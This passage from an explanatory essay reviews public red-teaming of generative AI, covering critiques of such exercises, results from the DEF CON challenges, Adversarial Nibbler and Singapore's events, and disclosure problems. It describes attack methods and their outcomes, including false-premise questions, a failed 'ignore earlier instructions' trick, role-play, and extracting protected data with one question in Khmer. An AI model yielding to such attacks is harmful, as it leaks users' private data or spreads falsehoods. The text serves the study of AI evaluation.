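Other critics object that participation lends a company legitimacy. Singh and colleagues cite two workshop papers from 2024. Samantha Dalal, Siobhan Mackenzie Hall and Nari Johnson ask in their title who benefits from "inclusion" in generative AI, and parth sarin writes about the "institutional capture" of crowdsourced evaluations. A company can invite thousands of people to test its model and still choose the questions, the judges and the response. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* commends OpenAI for asking outsiders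 to look for flaws, but asks who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention.

Most people may also prefer not to take part. Samantha, a government expert on AI risk who helped organise a public event, said the public doesn't care about the details of how AI is designed and that "they just want to be protected". If she is right, asking people to help test a product may give them a job they expect companies and governments to do.

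Singh and colleagues concede much of this criticism, acknowledging that restricting people to commenting on finished systems reflects an imbalance of power. They propose recruiting participants more fairly and giving them something in return, such as knowledge, contacts and a chance to discuss their concerns. Amari, another student at DEF CON, valued being around experts and wanted more people from the Black community to have the same opportunity, so that they would not fall behind others who were already using chatbots. The organisers also published a dataset of conversations from the challenge, so people outside the companies could also learn from it.

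This is a good answer to the claim that participants get nothing, but it does not settle whether they get enough. Singh and colleagues list four kinds of compensation, from recognition to employment, without saying when unpaid work becomes unfair. In a competition with prizes, only the winners receive money. The researchers paid their own interviewees, which suggests that at least small events could pay people for an afternoon of testing.

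Publishing the data does not solve Zuri's problem either. It lets independent researchers use the conversations, but it also gives every AI company access to them, and anything personal that a participant typed could spread further. Organisers would need to explain beforehand who will receive the data and let people withdraw their contributions before publication. Such terms would protect participants better than a general commitment to reciprocity.

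### Security theatre, assurance and accountability

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* concludes that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater", the practice of making people feel safer without making them safer. The paper reviews earlier exercises and comments sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and finds that public discussion of red-teaming did more to calm regulators than to offer them a concrete solution. It still treats the term as a useful broad label for many kinds of evaluation, and offers a bank of questions for organisers to answer, intended to make exercises more meaningful.

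Tech Policy Press' *Red-Teaming AI* argues that vague tests let companies "self-certify" their products and control how others hold them to account. Companies can also rig a test. Singh and colleagues cite Micah Zenko's examples of organisations that took certain machines offline before a penetration test to avoid an embarrassing result. A developer could similarly ask volunteers to look only for problems it had already fixed.

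Jiahao Chen made a related objection in an October 2023 essay, *Red Teaming Is about Assurance, Not Accountability*. Assurance is evidence that a system works as it should. Accountability requires someone who can demand an explanation from the people responsible and impose consequences on them. Testers can list failures, but they usually have no power to delay a release or compensate a victim.

Even the assurance that red-teaming provides is limited. James Anderson wrote in a 1972 study of computer security that tiger teams could reveal flaws but "provide no basis for asserting that a system is secure". If a team failed to break in, the system's security was unknown, though Anderson added that no known team had failed so far. According to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people still tend to hear a promise to red-team a model as a promise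 that the model will be safe.

Singh and colleagues largely agree. They write that red-teaming is not a formal mechanism of accountability and contrast it with auditing. An external auditor should have no conflict of interest with the organisation under review, whereas a red team is supposed to help that organisation improve. The team therefore needs to think independently but also understand the organisation well enough to be useful. Singh and colleagues argue, however, that a company's decisions before, during and after an exercise still matter when others judge its conduct. A court or regulator would want to know, for example, if a developer released a model after testers had warned it about a fault.

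That is a sound reply to Chen, provided the court or regulator can see the findings. It doesn't fully answer the charge of theatre, because an exercise can be open, varied and educational and still have no effect on the product. Pearce called red-teaming "kind of a waste of time" when developers have no process for using the results in their work.

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) sets out when red-teaming works. This policy brief dates from October 2023, about sixteen months before the report, and shares three authors with it. It says that the flaws should be well defined, outsiders should have access to the system and the results, and the exercise should be part of a broader assessment. The organisation should also have committed plans and resources to deal with what testers find. The brief rejects red-teaming as a "seal of approval"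 and recommends combining it with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. It also says that red-teaming cannot make up for a lack of enforceable regulation.

Outsiders can use these conditions to check whether a public red-teaming event is only for show. Before the event, they could ask the company which staff will handle the findings, how much money it has set aside, and what it will publish. If the company can't answer by then, it is unlikely to have answers later.

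In their 2023 brief, Friedler and colleagues wrote that red-teaming is not an effective way to assess complex notions such as fairness, because people will argue over whether a result is really unfair. The 2025 report, by contrast, treats such arguments as a reason to involve more of the public. The two positions are compatible only if red-teaming serves two different purposes. As a test, it works best on faults that everyone recognises, such as a leaked credit card number. It can also help people work out what they mean by fairness, but this will not produce a score that a regulator can use to approve or reject a model.

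Singh and colleagues mostly defend the second use, though they could have said so more plainly. Companies and governments often want red-teaming for the first. Unless the two uses are distinguished, a company could hold a public discussion about fairness and present it as evidence that its model had passed a test.

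## What public exercises found and what followed

The public has been testing generative AI in organised exercises since the summer of 2023. The results bear on whether outsiders find failures that others miss, whether participants learn anything, and whether developers act on the findings. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested in the early exercises, so those scores are mainly of historical interest.

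### Whether outsiders find what others miss

The Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON in August 2023 was the largest of the three events that Singh and colleagues observed. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' summary of their initial data, reports 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations, and graders accepted 2,702 (42%).

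Success varied widely by challenge. The acceptance rates below come from the organisers' transparency report, as quoted in The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024). The conversation counts come from the organisers' summary.

| What the model had to do | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
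| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Participants submitted only the conversations they believed had worked, so these percentages, including the 76% for calculations, show how often graders agreed with them rather than how often a model fails. The data can't be used to rank the developers either, because the conversations did not carry the developers' names. Some companies also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reproduces parts of the transparency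 report.

Telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 tries at the contest. Contestants did better by asking questions that assumed something false. One asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot wrote about the country's large reserves of ore. The evidence on role-play is mixed. A summary reproduced by OODA Loop lists it among the successful strategies, while The Washington Post reported that the familiar role-play tricks mostly failed.

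Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the transparency report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps focus less on elaborate attacks and more on chatbots that confirm users' misconceptions. This supports Singh and colleagues' argument about ordinary use, since a misinformed customer could easily ask the question about Qatar in good faith. It does not show that the developers had missed the problem, because the published results include no comparison with an in-house team given the same models and the same amount of time.

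The Adversarial Nibbler challenge is better evidence on this point because it examined a gap that a developer had admitted. OpenAI acknowledged that its testing of DALL·E 2 had done too little to look for harmful pictures produced by innocent requests. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) asked the public to look for such pictures. A participant typed a description, and the website returned up to 12 pictures from five image generators without identifying which generator had made each one. The participant then picked out a harmful picture and recorded what was wrong with it, which group it targeted and how the request had produced it.

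In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried the site and 88 submitted something. The round produced more than 10,000 pairs of requests and pictures. Some participants got gory images by describing harmless things that look violent. A filter that checks only for violent words could miss these requests.

Five trained raters checked each submission. On sample items with known answers, they averaged 92% accuracy in judging whether a picture was safe and 82% in judging whether a request was safe. Quaye and colleagues say the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. A participant might therefore recognise an insult that all five raters missed. Judging by visits to the website, however, 57.5% of the participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa. In *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024) describe a second round with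 communities in sub-Saharan Africa.

Some failures came to light only because of who was taking part. GNAReddy, the student who asked about her home town in India, described it as a place that "even Google doesn't know". In February 2024, at an event in Tulsa's Greenwood district, someone asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir, and the model failed to answer. A company's testers would have to know about Oscarville before they could ask about it. Singh and colleagues call the answer GNAReddy received a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up, but by her own account it was only vague, which is less likely to mislead anyone.

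The AI Democracy Projects used professional knowledge in a similar way in January 2024. Proof News, a journalism organisation, and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study brought together state and local election officials, researchers, journalists and people from civil society. An election official can spot a wrong registration deadline that most other testers would accept. The group put each question to five models at once and rated the answers for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. Proof News reported that the raters judged about half the answers inaccurate.

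Governments have also begun to support public exercises. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the 2025 paper by Matthew Kennedy and co-authors, describes three from late 2024. In the US pilot, open to any adult resident, 457 people enrolled to test three models. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. Giving each model a job partly answers Sven Cattell's objection that testers have no description to judge a model against, because a guide meant to avoid spoilers has clearly failed if it gives away an ending.

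The organisers then drew on the pilot's 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise at a security conference. Those testers examined office software from four suppliers and judged whether the US government's list of AI risks was a useful guide for testing. The third exercise, in Singapore, looked for cultural stereotypes in four models. It involved people from nine countries in person and more than 300 online, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Kennedy and co-authors call the results of the conference exercise scientifically significant, but their paper gives no success rates for any of the three exercises. The paper shows that public bodies can organise large exercises, but not that these find more than a company's own staff would.

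Singapore repeated the exercise in 2026. This time, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, in English and in regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data from an app in English. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, a single simple question was enough. A team working only in English would have missed this security flaw. This is one comparison from initial observations, and IMDA promised a full report for later in the year.

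### What participants learned

Most of the evidence on learning comes from what participants and organisers said afterwards. SeedAI, which helped organise the DEF CON challenge, flew in 220 students from 18 states. GNAReddy said that many of her peers planned to go back to college and start projects on generative AI. Gavin, the cybersecurity practitioner, thought the main benefit was letting people see for themselves how easily a model will output anything and conclude, "maybe I shouldn't trust it."

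A contest may not be the best way to teach red-teaming. The DEF CON winner had 21 accepted submissions, while participants averaged about 1.2, so many people probably left without any. Samantha, the government expert who helped organise a public event, expected this because, she said, someone always does far better than everyone else. The top three each won a graphics processor worth $4,500. Such prizes reward people who already have the skills, though beginners may still learn something from a failed attempt.

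Participants at the Greenwood event looked for failures and also tried out uses of AI in areas important to Black life. SeedAI and Black Tech Street, a local organisation, called the event "purple-teaming", which means that attackers and defenders work together. In one challenge, participants had a language model draw up a launch plan for a business idea, including its finances and marketing. Whistledown, the participant who wanted organisers to introduce the material in stages, said even this was too advanced for some people there. Whistledown compared it to giving "caviar to a baby", who should start with milk and move on to soft food.

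Luke, an AI safety expert at a nonprofit, saw another benefit in inviting community college students. Each college has its own local industries and problems, so students can test whether a model is useful for a particular job. They may learn more from this than from trying to make a chatbot insult someone, and the developer gets a more realistic test.

None of these accounts shows how much anyone learned, and without a test it is hard to tell whether an event that people enjoyed also taught them anything. Organisers could test this fairly easily by asking participants to pick out the false statements in a set of chatbot answers before the event, and in a similar set a month later.

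### From one bad answer to a measured problem

There is little public evidence that the 2023 DEF CON challenge changed any developer's model. Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers shared the data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, used the published conversations for a bounty programme in 2024. These results are useful, but they show what people other than the developers did with the data. Tech Policy Press noticed a similar gap in a later OpenAI challenge and asked for more information on how the company acts on findings.

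One reason for the gap is that a single bad answer rarely changes a company's policy. Paras, the responsible-AI practitioner, said people inside a company "push back" against one example. Colleagues have to look for more cases, see whether they form a pattern, and compare the pattern with harms the company already recognises. If it matches none, someone has to define and label a new harm, which Paras called "an excruciatingly long and drawn-out process".

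This caution is partly justified, because a generative model can answer the same request differently each time. In Singapore's 2026 exercise, IMDA saw an app protect its data once and reveal it another time in response to the same request. Testers therefore need to collect enough answers to distinguish a pattern from chance. Tarleton Gillespie, for example, asked each of four AI tools for a short love story 50 times to study what the tools assumed about the characters. If a large majority of the stories had two wealthy lovers, that would be evidence of a bias, but one such story would mean little.

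Companies also have to decide what to measure first. Paras pointed out that this choice delays work on everything else, because developers cannot fix a problem they don't understand. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) describes responsible-AI harms as "pervasive but difficult to measure". Leaked credit card numbers are easy to count and everyone agrees they are bad, so companies could easily put them ahead of insults that are harder to count and that only one community recognises, even if the insults affect more people.

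The DEF CON organisers changed their approach in 2024. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* describes the first event as a search for "single examples of the model behaving poorly" and asks participants in the second for proper evaluations, written up as reports. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls the new version "less flashy and more procedural". At the second event, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). They filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 in bounties. A panel from OLMo's safety programme decided which reports warranted a change to the model's documentation.

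That is the clearest case among these exercises of a developer acting on what outsiders found. The action was limited, because the panel ruled on how the institute described the model and its hazards, not on how the model behaved. Better documentation helps programmers decide whether to build with OLMo, but it probably won't reach the people who use what they build.

### Why developers cannot simply patch a model

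"There is no such thing as the definitive patch" for a language model, said Zhì, the expert on AI governance. Programmers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines and sending everyone an update. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, so there is usually no faulty line to rewrite.

Developers have several partial remedies. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or add a filter that blocks certain requests and answers. They can also change the software around the model, which Gavin said is often the real solution. If customers can get a shop's chatbot to reveal card numbers, the shop can remove the chatbot's access to those numbers.

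A fix can also cause a new failure. Grace, who audits algorithmic systems, called adding words about race or gender to requests for pictures of doctors "a pretty reasonable intervention." The same technique led Google's Gemini to produce images of multiracial Nazi-era soldiers. Retraining a large model from scratch costs millions of dollars, and Peter, an auditor, did not think red-team findings would justify it. Some corrections may therefore have to wait for the next model.

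The people who understand a model are often not the ones who control its use. Jasmine, the AI safety practitioner, could change her model's training data and objective, but her company's customers then trained it further on data she never saw. The customers decided where to use it, though they knew less than she did about how to correct it. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), it can no longer withdraw the model, because other people can keep and share copies.

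### Who hears about a flaw

These delays partly explain why contracted testers rarely learn what changed. A correction may arrive months later, in a different model and alongside many other changes. Companies also tend to treat red-teaming as an internal matter. David, the auditor, heard only that the developer "might use these prompts" to update its safety filters. Ordinary users know even less. Kabir, who works on machine-learning ethics in industry, said that chatbots' feedback buttons are probably a decent way to collect complaints, but that outsiders cannot tell how the complaints affect retraining.

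Confidentiality agreements make developers more willing to show unfinished models to outsiders, but also lead some testers to keep quiet about flaws. If an agreement expired a fixed time after the tester reported a flaw, testers would have much less reason to keep quiet.

People who test AI models without a contract risk losing their accounts or even being sued. A contestant at DEF CON earned points for getting a credit card number out of a model, but someone who tried the same thing at home on a commercial chatbot might break its terms of service. In March 2024, prominent AI researchers asked OpenAI, Meta and other companies to allow independent research. When Singh and colleagues published their report in February 2025, US law still did not protect good-faith testers. Companies can offer a safe harbor voluntarily, but a company that protects only the testers it has approved still controls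 who may look for flaws.

The lack of protection also weakens coordinated disclosure, which computer security teams developed for software. A tester who has broken the terms of service may be afraid to make the initial private report to the system's owner. The waiting period before publication is also based on the expectation of a fix. If a developer can only reduce a problem, it could keep asking for more time, while publishing early could give attackers a method that still works.

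Many flaws don't need this much secrecy. Attackers gain a lot from a method for extracting private data but very little from learning that a chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline, and voters would benefit from hearing about the error immediately. Emily, the AI safety practitioner, wanted companies to publish everything they safely could.

Some developers already list known flaws in model cards and system cards, which describe a model or a whole product and its limits. In its card for DALL·E 3, for instance, OpenAI acknowledges that the image generator tends to produce stereotypes. Such warnings let people avoid uses where a model is likely to fail. However, the developer writes the card and decides what goes in it. Even at the 2024 DEF CON event, where outsiders found the flaws, the panel that ruled on changes to the documentation represented OLMo's own safety programme.
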